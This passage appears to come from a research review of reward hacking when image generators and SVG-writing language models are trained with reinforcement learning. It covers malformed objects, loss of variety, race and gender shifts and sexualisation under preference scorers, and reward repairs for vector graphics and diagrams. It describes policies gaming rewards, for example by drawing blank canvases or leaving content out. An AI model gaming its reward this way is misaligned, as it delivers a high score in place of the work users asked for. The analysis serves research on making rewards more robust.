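| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

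The smaller model's grades improved on all three measures under every reward, so the falling scores during training did not mean that its pictures had become worse overall. The clearest case of reward hacking was the larger model under HPS, whose aesthetic grade rose by 0.10 while realism fell by 0.07 and consistency fell slightly. Its pictures were better than the smaller model's to begin with, which may have left less room for the reward to improve them and more room to make them worse.

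### Malformed objects under every reward

Malformed objects and bodies appeared under all four rewards. The pictures contained bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head.

None of the rewards checks the local structure of an object. Grounding DINO only detects the object, and ORM only scores whether the image fits the prompt. HPS was trained on choices between whole images, so bright colour can raise its score by more than a malformed hand lowers it.

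Hong and colleagues made two images for the prompt "rubber sole shoes and a wooden chair", one sound and the other visibly malformed. Grounding DINO gives both 0.4 and ORM gives both 1.0, while HPS gives the sound image 0.3293 and the malformed one 0.3362. If both were rollouts in the same GRPO group, the first two rewards would give them equal advantages, and HPS would give the malformed one the higher advantage. Hong and colleagues also tested other scorers on a larger set of such pairs, and these also failed to rank the sound image first reliably.

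The same example shows why combining two rewards helped only in part. Any positively weighted sum of HPS and Grounding DINO is higher for the malformed image, because the detector scores both images equally and HPS scores the malformed one slightly higher. A second reward can correct the first only where it measures something the first misses. Grounding DINO measures whether the requested objects are present, which training on HPS alone had made worse. The combined run gave steadier, more moderate gains, and on WISE it beat HPS alone for consistency and realism at both model sizes. But the detector doesn't penalise oversaturated colour, so the images were still oversaturated.

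It is less clear that training caused the malformed objects. Hong and colleagues built a separate artifact detector, which they later used as an extra reward, and training on any of the four original rewards did not meaningfully raise its score. On EvalAlign, a benchmark that checks whether objects look physically plausible, the smaller model scored 0.764 before training and between 0.756 and 0.784 afterwards. These results suggest that the untrained model already made such mistakes and that training mostly failed to remove them, which still counts as reward hacking under the broad definition.

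### Preference mode collapse

A policy can also raise its score by making every picture alike. Scores for single images don't reveal this loss of variety, because each picture may look good on its own. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, their measures of image quality all went up, but different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures in a single style.

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines preference mode collapse as a form of reward hacking in which the policy converges on a narrow range of high-scoring outputs. The paper introduces DivGenBench to measure this collapse, using 3,200 prompts divided equally among faces, artistic styles, layouts and tones. Most of the prompts explicitly describe something different, such as an elderly South Asian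 woman with arched eyebrows or a fire hydrant in the Rococo style, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a model can still produce variety on request.

For faces, a recognition network turns each of $N$ generated faces into a list of numbers $v_i$, and the score is the average similarity over all pairs:

$$\mathrm{IDS} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_j\|}.$$

A higher value means the faces look more alike. For style, Chen and colleagues match each generated picture with the closest painting in a large collection. They then estimate what share of the collection the model would eventually reach and divide it by the same figure for real paintings. The layout score is one minus the average overlap between the positions of objects in pictures made from the same prompt. The tone score is the sum of the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across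 the pictures.

They trained FLUX.1-dev, a widely used open image generator, on HPS for 300 steps, separately with Flow-GRPO and with DanceGRPO, another adaptation of GRPO to image generators. They then repeated the runs with the CLIP score added to the reward.

| Model | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tone variety | HPS | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
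| FLUX, untrained | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 | 0.517 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS + CLIP | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 | 0.333 | 0.581 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS + CLIP | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 | 0.343 | 0.636 |

With HPS as the only reward, both methods raised the HPS score but lost variety on every measure, and Flow-GRPO lost three quarters of its style coverage. GenEval accuracy also fell, and PickScore barely changed (0.240 before training, 0.239 and 0.241 after), which agrees with what Hong and colleagues saw in a different generator. Adding the CLIP score as a reward made the HPS gain smaller. It brought the variety of faces back to at least the original level but restored only part of the variety in layout and tone, and style coverage under DanceGRPO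 fell further.

Chen and colleagues showed 20 evaluators 80 sets of pictures and asked which of five models best reflected the variety requested. For tone, the evaluators chose untrained FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. Many of the Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO pictures had the same bright look even when the prompt asked for black and white or for dark, "low key" lighting.

### Biased scorers or a flawed objective

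Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to the preference model's biases. In one example, the policy produces an oily, overworked picture for a prompt requesting minimalism, and HPS still scores it highly. When they added the word "realistic" to the prompt for a glossy picture, the picture's score dropped, and they use this effect to correct the reward during training. In their survey of GRPO methods, Liu and colleagues also attribute the collapse to reward models that give higher scores to certain styles, compositions and colour schemes.

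A rival explanation is that maximising any score destroys variety, however good the score. DRaFT's developers had taken the collapse as a sign of deficient rewards. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) disputes this and argues that collapse onto a few images is unavoidable when the objective is the expected reward. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, set out the argument for training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. For a prompt $c$, the best possible policy gives an image $x$ the probability

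$$\pi^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,c)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward and $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model produces two images equally often, and their rewards are 0.30 and 0.31. With $\beta = 0.01$, the optimal policy makes the second image 2.7 times as often as the first. With $\beta = 0.001$, it does so about 22,000 times as often. As $\beta$ approaches zero, only the image with the highest reward remains.

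The KL penalty is also weaker in practice than this formula suggests, because training computes it only on images that the current policy produces. Once the policy has stopped producing some kind of picture, nothing in the sampled images pushes it to start again. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) also points out that the reward model scores each image alone, so a group of near-copies can all score highly.

The argument from the objective accounts well for the near-identical pictures in *Flow-GRPO*. It also explains why DRaFT could not stop its pictures from collapsing by randomly switching off up to 95% of the aesthetic scorer's units during training. According to *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, switching off units only replaces one reward with another, which the generator then maximises.

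But the formula applies to each prompt separately. Under an accurate scorer, the best Pointillist picture and the best Baroque picture would still look different, so maximising the score would not by itself make them alike. The loss of style and tone on DivGenBench, whose prompts specify a style or tone, therefore points to a biased scorer. Training on some prompts can also affect the images for others, because the same network generates them all. A DRaFT model trained on just 45 animal prompts applied its new style to other subjects, and a model trained on a much larger set sometimes made detailed pictures when the prompt called for a simple one.

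### Changes to the people in the picture

A prompt such as "photo of a doctor" doesn't specify race or gender, so neither makes the picture better or worse. If the score depends on race or gender anyway, an optimiser can raise it by changing them. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens with PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, CLIP and the Aesthetic Score in *Bias at the End of the Score*.

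They did not train a generator. They used a method called ReNO, which leaves the generator $G$ unchanged and adjusts the random noise $\varepsilon$ from which it makes a picture for the prompt $p$:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon}\, R\big(G(\varepsilon, p),\, p\big).$$

The program follows the reward's gradient for 100 steps, with a term that keeps the noise close to ordinary noise. The experiment shows the direction in which each score pushes a single picture, but not how far a policy would move in training, where a KL penalty or a second reward might hold it back. As a control, the researchers also optimised a simple measure of fine detail that uses no human preferences or training data.

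One test for sexualised content used prompts such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike" and compared the results of an unsafe-image classifier before and after optimisation. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of images classified as unsafe by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Some optimised images showed sexualised poses or nudity, although no prompt called for either.

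For race and gender, they first searched for starting noise that, with a neutral prompt about an occupation, produced a person of a particular apparent race and gender. They then optimised 1,800 of these starting points and classified the people again. The table shows how often the apparent race or gender changed.

| Score optimised | Non-White to White | Female to male |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% | 16.2% |
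| ImageReward | 76.1% | 38.6% |
| CLIP | 36.2% | 25.8% |
| PickScore | 21.0% | 11.1% |
| Aesthetic Score | 19.9% | 8.3% |
| Control | 19.6% | 8.8% |

Each figure in the first column is the average for people who first appeared Asian, Black or Latino. In the control, where the score had nothing to do with people, about a fifth of them came to look White. The share was no higher with PickScore or the Aesthetic Score, but it was far higher with HPS and ImageReward. So the model that sexualised women most had little effect on apparent race.

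When Abdel Magid and colleagues minimised HPS, 74.2% of the people who had appeared Black in the images still appeared Black afterwards, compared with 11.9% when they maximised it.

These results concern apparent race. The researchers tried a skin-tone classifier but dropped it because lighting and shading changed its estimates too much. They then used CLIP to compare each generated person with photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender. HPS is a version of CLIP, so it may share some errors with the classifier. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the large gap between HPS and the control.

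The scores show similar biases even without optimisation. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of existing images that differed mainly in the race and gender of the person. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest on average, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest". For prompts about occupations, the preference models tended to give higher scores when the person's gender matched that of most people in the job in the United States. A developer who generates several images and keeps the one with the highest score would therefore introduce the same bias without training a model.

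## The view that visual rewards need repair and combination

Many developers who have seen a model exploit a visual reward keep the reward and fix it. They change the calculation so that the exploit no longer raises the score, and they add other scores so that a drawing that exploits one does worse on another. Most of this work is on SVG generation, where a target image is often available for comparison.

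One reason to keep using visual rewards is that they cost less than human ratings. Rodriguez and colleagues scored over a million drawings in a single training run, far more than human raters could have judged. Their program only had to render each file and compare two images, so any picture could serve as a target without a human label. A fixed calculation also gives the same drawing the same score every time, and a developer who distrusts a score can repeat the calculation and see which part produced it. The other reason is that models trained on such scores have improved a great deal.

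### The terms of the RLRF reward

Rodriguez and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Rendering Feedback (RLRF). Its image-to-SVG reward starts from the normalised pixel reward, $2\rho - 1$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the pixels of the two images.

A second term makes the same comparison on edges. A Canny edge detector marks the pixels where brightness changes sharply, and the program then thickens the marks by one pixel on each side and blurs them. Unlike the plain pixel reward, this term tolerates small position errors. If an edge one pixel wide is drawn one pixel away from its target, the two don't overlap. After thickening, both are three pixels wide and share two thirds of their width, which is more than the half that a drawing needs to beat an empty canvas on squared error. The plain pixel term is still useful because edges carry little information about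 fill colours.

The perceptual term uses DreamSim, either on the images themselves or on their edges. The paper prints it as

$$R_{\mathrm{sim}} = 1 - 2 \times \mathrm{sim},$$

and describes $\mathrm{sim}$ as a similarity between −1 and 1. This can't be right. Two identical images have a similarity of 1 and would earn −1, while images with opposite features would earn 3, so training would push the drawings away from their targets. The formula does make sense if the quantity is a distance, $d = 1 - s$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity:

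$$R_{\mathrm{sim}} = 1 - 2(1 - s) = 2s - 1.$$

Identical images now score 1, and the term has the same form as the pixel reward but uses feature similarity instead of pixel correlation. Training on the DreamSim term alone made the drawings more accurate, so the code almost certainly used a distance.

The remaining term is the length reward, which discourages code much longer than half the reference. The total is a weighted sum, $R_{\mathrm{total}} = \sum_k w_k R_k$. Under the mean-centred form of GRPO, the advantage of a rollout is then the same weighted sum of its advantages on the separate terms:

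$$A_i = \sum_k w_k \big(R_{k,i} - \bar{R}_k\big).$$

A term's influence therefore depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary across the rollouts in a group. If pixel rewards in a group span 0.4 and DreamSim rewards span 0.05, the pixel term has about eight times the influence at equal weights. A sum also lets a drawing offset a lower score on one term with a higher score on another, which is harmless when both terms measure fidelity but less so when one is easy to satisfy.

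### What RLRF achieved

Rodriguez and colleagues applied the method to StarVector-1B, a small model built for image-to-SVG, and to two general vision-language models they had first fine-tuned on 1.7 million SVG files. The table gives results on a test set of complex drawings. Lower is better for MSE and LPIPS.

| Model | MSE | SSIM | DINO | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarVector-1B, before | 4.60 | 87.00 | 96.00 | 9.22 |
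| StarVector-1B, after | 3.46 | 88.00 | 98.00 | 7.51 |
| 3-billion-parameter model, before | 9.48 | 78.40 | 92.60 | 17.44 |
| 3-billion-parameter model, after | 4.79 | 88.76 | 95.97 | 10.97 |
| 7-billion-parameter model, before | 8.60 | 79.40 | 93.00 | 16.58 |
| 7-billion-parameter model, after | 4.01 | 89.18 | 96.31 | 9.74 |

The improvement in LPIPS and SSIM matters most because neither metric was in the reward. GPT-4o, a much larger general model, had an MSE of 16.92 on the same test. LIVE, a program that fits shapes to each image by gradient descent, had an MSE of 2.22, but it took about 20 minutes per image and its files were about 18,000 tokens longer than the references.

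Some of these figures make the method look slightly better than it is. The evaluation kept the candidate with the lowest MSE out of five for each image. This is a fair way to use the model, because the user also has the target image, but a single attempt would score worse. Another table in the paper gives the 3-billion-parameter model an MSE of 7.48 before reinforcement learning, with the other three figures unchanged. One of the two MSE numbers is presumably a misprint, so the true gain may be smaller.

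Visual feedback also could not replace training on example code. When Rodriguez and colleagues skipped the supervised stage for the 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning only lowered its MSE from 23.10 to 14.23, whereas supervised training alone lowered it to 8.60. GRPO has little to reinforce when the model rarely produces a decent drawing.

The gains carried over only partly to emojis, fonts and icons, which were absent from training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, DINO similarity and LPIPS improved on all three, but SSIM fell from 81.85 to 73.87 on emojis, from 88.88 to 88.11 on fonts and from 88.34 to 81.64 on icons. Rodriguez and colleagues write that reinforcement learning improved every metric on emojis and fonts, but their table shows that SSIM fell on both.

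### A gate and a baseline

Adding terms did not save Yan and colleagues, whose summed reward taught their model to draw almost nothing. They rebuilt it as a product. The first factor is 1 if the file renders and 0 if it doesn't. The second is based on $\mathrm{sim}$, the cosine similarity between the DINO features of the drawing and the target, from which they subtract the similarity $\mathrm{sim}_\varnothing$ that a blank canvas would have with the same target:

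$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{renders}] \times \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{sim} - \mathrm{sim}_\varnothing}{1 - \mathrm{sim}_\varnothing}\right).$$

A blank canvas scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1, whatever the target. The product removes the fixed bonus for rendering, because a file that renders earns nothing unless its picture scores above 0. The subtraction removes the points that a blank canvas gets for resembling a mostly white diagram.

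Either change alone would leave part of the incentive in place. In the earlier example, the blank canvas has a similarity of 0.6 and the good drawing 0.9. The last column shows the share of attempts in which the good drawing must render to earn more on average than the blank canvas.

| Reward | Blank canvas | Good drawing, if it renders | Rendering rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.80 | 0.95 | 84% |
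| Sum with baseline subtracted | 0.50 | 0.875 | 57% |
| Product | 0.60 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Product with baseline subtracted | 0 | 0.75 | any above zero |

Before reinforcement learning, the model's files rendered too rarely to meet any of the first three thresholds, so only the last reward would have reliably favoured drawing something.

Subtracting $\mathrm{sim}_\varnothing$ helps because some files fail to render. Those files score 0 either way, but the subtraction lowers a blank canvas's score from far above theirs to the same level. If every file in a group rendered, the subtraction would change only the scale and the clipping, because GRPO already subtracts the group's mean and so ignores any constant.

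Because of the clipping, any drawing less similar to the target than a blank canvas also scores 0, so GRPO can't distinguish a poor attempt from an empty page. Yan and colleagues sampled only four rollouts per image, and the policy learns nothing from a group in which all four fall below the baseline.

The ablation compares the two rewards after the same supervised training. LPIPS here reflects both reliability and accuracy because failed files greatly worsen the score.

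| Training | Rendered, easy | LPIPS, easy | Rendered, medium | LPIPS, medium | Rendered, hard | LPIPS, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 56.0% | 0.663 | 45.5% | 0.716 | 27.0% | 0.841 |
| Summed reward | 74.4% | 0.690 | 59.3% | 0.759 | 40.5% | 0.839 |
| Gated reward | 84.0% | 0.596 | 75.6% | 0.618 | 55.0% | 0.728 |

Yan and colleagues attribute the whole difference to multiplying instead of adding, arguing that the components and data were the same. But the gated run also dropped the code-length term and, according to their description of the method, added the baseline. The experiment shows that the new reward as a whole beats the old one, but not how much of the improvement comes from the gate.

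The table also allows a rough estimate of the quality of the drawings that rendered. If each failure counts as an LPIPS of 1, the easy files that rendered averaged about 0.40 after supervised training, 0.58 after the summed reward and 0.52 after the gated one. (The same calculation reproduces the published figures for valid files from two untrained models.) The average rendered drawing was thus less faithful after reinforcement learning than before, even with the gated reward. The model may not have drawn worse, though, because the files that began to render were probably the harder ones. A separate comparison restricted to valid files gives the final model 0.39 over all difficulties, whereas this method would give 0.51, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. It seems safe to say that the gated reward gave users many more working files and undid some of the harm of the summed one.

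### Fitting the terms to the drawings

In *RefineSVG*, Liu and colleagues keep the weighted sum but change its parts. They convert mean squared error into a reward between 0 and 1 with $\exp(-3\,\mathrm{MSE})$. They add DINO similarity, which they set to zero when it falls below 0.3 so that a badly wrong picture earns nothing from it. The third part discourages redundant elements by scoring the file's length in tokens, with the full score up to 1.5 times the reference length and zero beyond three times. Unlike the length term in RLRF, it does not reward the model for shortening a file that is already as short as the reference. The weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, in that order, and a file that is missing or fails to render gets a total reward of −0.5.

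The length term kept responses shorter, as Liu and colleagues intended. Without it, their 3-billion-parameter model's responses grew past 6,000 tokens early in training and settled near 1,500, compared with about 800 with it. The exact threshold and weights mattered less. In short runs, the final DINO similarity stayed between 0.852 and 0.854 for thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5, and between 0.841 and 0.857 for quite different weights. This is useful evidence for the view, because a combined reward that worked only at one exact setting would be of little use to others.

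The reasoning behind the gate, though, implies that *RefineSVG* should be at risk of collapsing to blank canvases. With the similarities used above and an MSE of 0.03 for both pictures, the blank scores 0.77 and the good drawing 0.92. Because failed renders are penalized, the good drawing would have to render nearly 90% of the time to earn more on average than the blank. The threshold of 0.3 doesn't help, because the blank's similarity is 0.6. Liu and colleagues report no such collapse. Perhaps their model already rendered reliably, or their targets, chosen for complexity, looked less like an empty page than white diagrams do.

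The 7-billion-parameter model's DINO similarity rose from 0.773 after supervised training to 0.921 in the finished system, and its LPIPS fell from 0.350 to 0.189. Part of this gain came from a step in which the model sees a map of its errors and can correct the drawing once. A version trained by reinforcement learning without that step reached 0.880 and 0.193, so the visual reward can account for most of the gain in DINO similarity and nearly all of the gain in LPIPS.

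Charts call for different terms. Because a small shift in a bar or a tick changes the data, *Chart2SVG* leaves out perceptual similarity and averages three geometric measures. One is SSIM. Another is PSNR, a logarithmic version of squared error, here divided by 40 decibels to bring it below 1. The third measures the overlap of the foregrounds, meaning the pixels that aren't background:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\mathrm{fg}} = \frac{|\mathrm{dilate}(\hat{M}) \cap M|}{|\hat{M} \cup M|},$$

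where $M$ is the foreground of the target and $\hat{M}$ that of the drawing. The dilation thickens the drawing by two pixels in every direction, so that a slight misalignment costs little. Separate terms reward valid code and penalise length.

This reward handles the blank canvas differently. An empty page has no foreground, so its overlap is zero, and its SSIM is close to zero. For a target with 3% black strokes, its PSNR score is still 0.38, but the average of the three is only about 0.15.

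The ablation in *Chart2SVG* suggests that the overlap term kept the model from drawing too little. Removing it raised the failure rate from 0.5% to 9.9%, and failures include pictures that are more than 97% background. PSNR, like squared error, favours a blank canvas over badly misplaced strokes, so without the overlap term, a model that can't place strokes reliably scores better by drawing less. Even with the term, reinforcement learning lowered the overlap in testing from 0.377 to 0.264 while raising PSNR from 6.8 to 14.0. The researchers take this to mean that a drawing can cover the right area with the wrong structure. Another possibility is that the other two terms still led the model to use less ink.

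The stricter geometry did not make the charts' data accurate either. When the researchers recovered the numbers from bar charts their 8-billion-parameter model drew, the list of values had the right length in 67% of cases, and numerical accuracy on the matched data was 18%. That was the best of the six systems they compared, but it is still far too low for a reader to trust the charts.

### Repairing a reward that has no target

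Text-to-SVG, which has no target image, is harder for this view. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with a gate and two similarities:

$$r = r_{\mathrm{fmt}}\,\big(\lambda_{\mathrm{Text}}\, r_{\mathrm{Text}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{Image}}\, r_{\mathrm{Image}}\big).$$

The gate $r_{\mathrm{fmt}}$ is 1 only if the answer follows the required layout and the code renders. The text term uses SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, to compare the drawing with the caption. The image term compares the drawing's DINO features with those of a reference picture when the training data include one. Half the captions described photographs and half described vector illustrations. Chen and colleagues removed illustrations of letters and words from the data so that the model would not learn to write the caption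 on the canvas.

Their benchmark tests colours, shapes, spatial relations and counts, and a judge model grades the results out of 100. The score rose from 8.8 to 60.8, compared with 57.4 for DeepSeek-R1, the best open model they tested, and 84.8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, the best closed one. The score for giving objects the right colour rose from 7.1 to 84.3, while the score for drawing the right total number of objects rose from 42.6 to 63.4, still below GPT-4o's 85.9. Rewarding a single similarity score for the whole picture seems to teach colour much better than counting.

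Here, replacing a weak scorer with a better one helped, but adding a second scorer contributed little. SigLIP alone averaged 0.596 on an automatic question-answering test of the pictures, compared with 0.545 to 0.571 for two versions of CLIP. Adding DINO models of four sizes left the result between 0.594 and 0.597, slightly raised the predicted human preference in most cases, and tended to make the drawings less varied. Chen and colleagues therefore used SigLIP alone for their final results.

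The model's programs grew longer and used more elements as training went on, the opposite of the blank-canvas collapse. At step 30 it built a motorcycle from four parts in roughly the wrong places. By step 900 it used eight parts and placed them correctly, still using the same basic shapes. It also began to add unrequested details, such as sprinkles on a cake or waves behind a surfer.

Chen and colleagues read these additions as a sign of richer and more coherent scenes. That may be right, but a similarity score also tends to rise when a picture contains anything associated with the caption, so the additions could be a mild form of gaming. The paper's most striking estimate has a similar weakness. The paper extrapolates that the model from step 30 would need between a million and a hundred million attempts per prompt to match the best results of later models. It judged the best results by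 SigLIP similarity, which training had maximised, so the estimate shows how far the policy moved towards high scores but can't show how much the pictures improved.

### Whether repairs can keep up

The main objection to this view is that each repair addresses an exploit somebody has already noticed. Rodriguez and colleagues fixed the resolution after their model had shrunk the canvas, and Yan and colleagues subtracted a baseline after theirs had emptied it. The method has no way to find the next exploit in advance, and a developer who tracks only the reward will think the run succeeded.

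Repairing a reward can also create new ways to exploit it. RLRF's length reward was meant to reduce bloated code, but it caused some runs to collapse. The overlap term in *Chart2SVG* is also exploitable, though nobody has reported a model exploiting it. The formula thickens the drawing before measuring the intersection, so a bar filled with single-pixel dots five pixels apart gets a perfect overlap score while covering only 4% of the area. The SSIM formula in the same reward ignores the sign of the correlation, so its structural part gives a picture with light and dark reversed the same credit as a correct one. The other terms would lower the scores of both pictures, which is a fair argument for combining terms, but each term's safety then depends on the others.

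Those who hold the view can reasonably answer that a repair to a fixed calculation is permanent. Once the target sets the resolution, no later model can gain by shrinking the canvas. Some repairs also remove an incentive, not just one way of exploiting it. Under the product, no file earns a bonus for rendering, whatever it contains. The baseline is a narrower repair because it cancels the credit only for a white page. A pale grey page or an empty frame would still earn something if it resembled the target more closely than the white page did. Supporters of the view can add that practically every reward is hackable in the formal sense, so demanding one that no policy could exploit would rule out the alternatives too.

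This answer is most convincing for image-to-SVG, where the target image limits what a high score can mean. Measures left out of the reward also improved along with it, at least on drawings like those in training. For text-to-SVG, a developer has to trust one network's score for how well a drawing matches its caption, and a fault in that network is much harder to find and fix than a fault in a formula.

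## The view that rewards must also check code, geometry and layout

Very different SVG files can produce the same image, so even a better image-based reward cannot correct faults that leave the image unchanged. These faults matter because people often want to edit a vector graphic after receiving it. Some researchers therefore argue that the reward must also depend on the code and the positions of the graphic's parts.

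Take a red disc. In SVG it needs only one line:

```
<circle cx="50" cy="50" r="40" fill="red"/>
```

A designer can enlarge a disc drawn as a single circle by changing one number. The same disc can also consist of 36 thin wedges, each a separate path with its own coordinates and colour, overlapping slightly so that no gaps show. To enlarge that version, the designer has to change all 36 pieces. Both files get almost the same picture score, so training does not favour the circle. For a complicated target image, a picture score may even favour fragments, because many small pieces can follow the image's outlines more closely than a few simple shapes.

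*Reason-SVG* (Xing, Xue and colleagues, 2025) shows that a picture score can depend very little on the code. The paper tested VectorFusion, which adjusts curves step by step under the guidance of an image generator, and LLM4SVG, a language model that writes SVG. VectorFusion's files contained about 2,500 drawing commands and shapes on average, while LLM4SVG's contained 45. Their average CLIP scores were still close, at 0.301 for VectorFusion and 0.293 for LLM4SVG.

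Other faults do change the picture, but too little to affect a score for the whole image. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GeoSVG-RL*, give the example of a connector that ends on the wrong side of a box. Similarly, if an arrow two pixels wide stops 20 pixels short of its box on an 800 by 600 canvas, only 40 of the 480,000 pixels are wrong, less than 0.01%, but a reader may no longer know what the arrow connects.

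### Tidy diagrams with too little in them

The model in *GVR-Coder* turns office documents and meeting notes into flowcharts, mind maps and similar diagrams. During training, Gemini 3 Pro inspects each rendered diagram for six kinds of defect, such as overlapping elements, faulty connections and text that overflows its box. If it finds $N$ defects, the reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{visual}} = \frac{\max(0,\ 6-N)}{6}.$$

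With this reward alone, the model moved towards very simple diagrams with few paths, because it could earn more by leaving out most of the content. For example, if each element had a 2% chance of causing a defect, a diagram with 60 elements would have 1.2 defects on average and earn about 0.80, while one with 10 elements would have 0.2 and earn about 0.97.

The developers added a second reward that counts structural tags, such as paths, circles and lines, in the generated file ($n_{\mathrm{gen}}$) and in a reference file ($n_{\mathrm{ref}}$):

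$$R_{\mathrm{complex}} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{n_{\mathrm{gen}}}{0.8\, n_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right).$$

The total is the sum of the two rewards. If the reference has 60 elements, the small diagram now scores 0.97 + 0.21 = 1.18 and the full one scores 0.80 + 1 = 1.80. This correction works in the opposite direction to a length reward, which can push a model towards files that are too short.

With both rewards, outputs tended to contain more path tags. The visual reward rose above 0.82 during training and the complexity reward above 0.90, while outputs stayed between 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. The share of test diagrams in which Gemini found no defect rose from 56.8% to 67.2%. The smaller of the two trained models also gained six percentage points under each of two other judge models.

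However, this ablation adds both rewards together. For the run with only the visual reward, *GVR-Coder* shows example pictures and a histogram of path tags but no acceptance rate. The main evidence for the second reward is therefore a higher tag count, which is close to what that reward measures.

### Connectors, labels and clean code

Li and colleagues check the geometry much more closely. Their model generates diagrams made of boxes, arrows and labels, and it writes a layout plan with the position of each box before it writes the SVG. A web browser then renders the file to measure the text, and a parser reads the shapes and connectors from the code. The reward is

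$$R = R_{\mathrm{exec}} + 0.6R_{\mathrm{fit}} + 0.5R_{\mathrm{overflow}} + 1.2R_{\mathrm{anchor}} + 1.1R_{\mathrm{text}} + 0.5R_{\mathrm{padding}} + 0.9R_{\mathrm{graph}} + 0.3R_{\mathrm{clean}}.$$

The first term is 1 if the file renders. $R_{\mathrm{fit}}$ is 1 if everything lies within the canvas, and $R_{\mathrm{overflow}}$ is a penalty for the share of the area outside it. $R_{\mathrm{anchor}}$ rewards connector ends that fall within 12 pixels of the correct point on a box. $R_{\mathrm{text}}$ is the share of labels that fit inside their boxes, and $R_{\mathrm{padding}}$ penalises labels less than 6 pixels from the edge. For the connections themselves, let $P$ be the share of drawn connections that are correct and $Q$ the share of required connections that appear. Then

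$$R_{\mathrm{graph}} = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}.$$

The last term concerns the way the code is written:

$$R_{\mathrm{clean}} = \frac{\text{number of standard elements (rectangles, text, lines and so on)}}{\text{number of all elements}}.$$

If circles count as standard elements, the one-line disc scores 1 and the 36 wedges score 0.

The ablation removes one term at a time. Each row of the table shows the measure that corresponds to the removed term.

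| Measure | Supervised model | Full reward | Full reward without this term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagrams within the canvas | 83.8 | 89.7 | 82.8 |
| Connector ends in place | 43.2 | 78.6 | 61.5 |
| Labels inside their boxes | 39.8 | 83.0 | 62.7 |
| Correct connections | 47.3 | 90.4 | 72.8 |
| Clean code | 50.2 | 91.8 | 83.6 |

Each reward term improved the measure it targets, but most of the improvement in clean code occurred even without the term that rewards it. This is probably because the parser can read a line element's endpoints directly but has to estimate those of a path, so the geometric checks would indirectly favour standard elements.

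Another run used a checker that read the SVG code without rendering it. Only 65.4% of labels fitted inside their boxes, because the width of a word depends on the font. Reliable checks on labels therefore need both the code and the rendered page.

These measures use nearly the same formulas as the reward, so gains on them show that training raised what it rewarded. Li and colleagues did not ask people to rate the diagrams. Even on these measures, the lead over systems trained for other purposes was often small. For example, 78.6% of connector ends were in place, compared with 76.6% for VFIG, which converts figures into SVG.

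The method also depends on knowing the right answer. The 48,000 training diagrams were synthetic, so the correct position of every box and arrow was known. A free-form picture, such as a drawing of a cat, has no list of correct connections, so only the cleanliness term and the simplest checks would still apply.

### Rewarding the stated design reasoning

Xing and colleagues extend the reward to the plan that their model writes before drawing. The plan has six stages, from a concept sketch through shapes and coordinates to final assembly. The reward is

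$$R = 0.1R_{\mathrm{think}} + 0.1R_{\mathrm{render}} + 0.6R_{\mathrm{semantic}} + 0.2R_{\mathrm{aesthetic}},$$

where $R_{\mathrm{render}}$ is 1 if the file renders, $R_{\mathrm{semantic}}$ is the CLIP score and $R_{\mathrm{aesthetic}}$ is the HPS score. $R_{\mathrm{think}}$ checks only for the markers that set the reasoning apart from the code, not what the reasoning contains. Picture scores thus still carry 80% of the weight, and nothing in the reward distinguishes the single circle from the 36 wedges.

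| Reward | CLIP score | HPS | Files that render | Answers with a valid plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.345 | 21.40 | 97.8% | 100% |
| Without reasoning markers | 0.313 | 20.15 | 97.1% | 85.3% |
| Without rendering check | 0.328 | 20.95 | 82.5% | 95.8% |
| Without CLIP | 0.289 | 20.50 | 97.5% | 98.1% |
| Without HPS | 0.341 | 18.25 | 97.6% | 100% |

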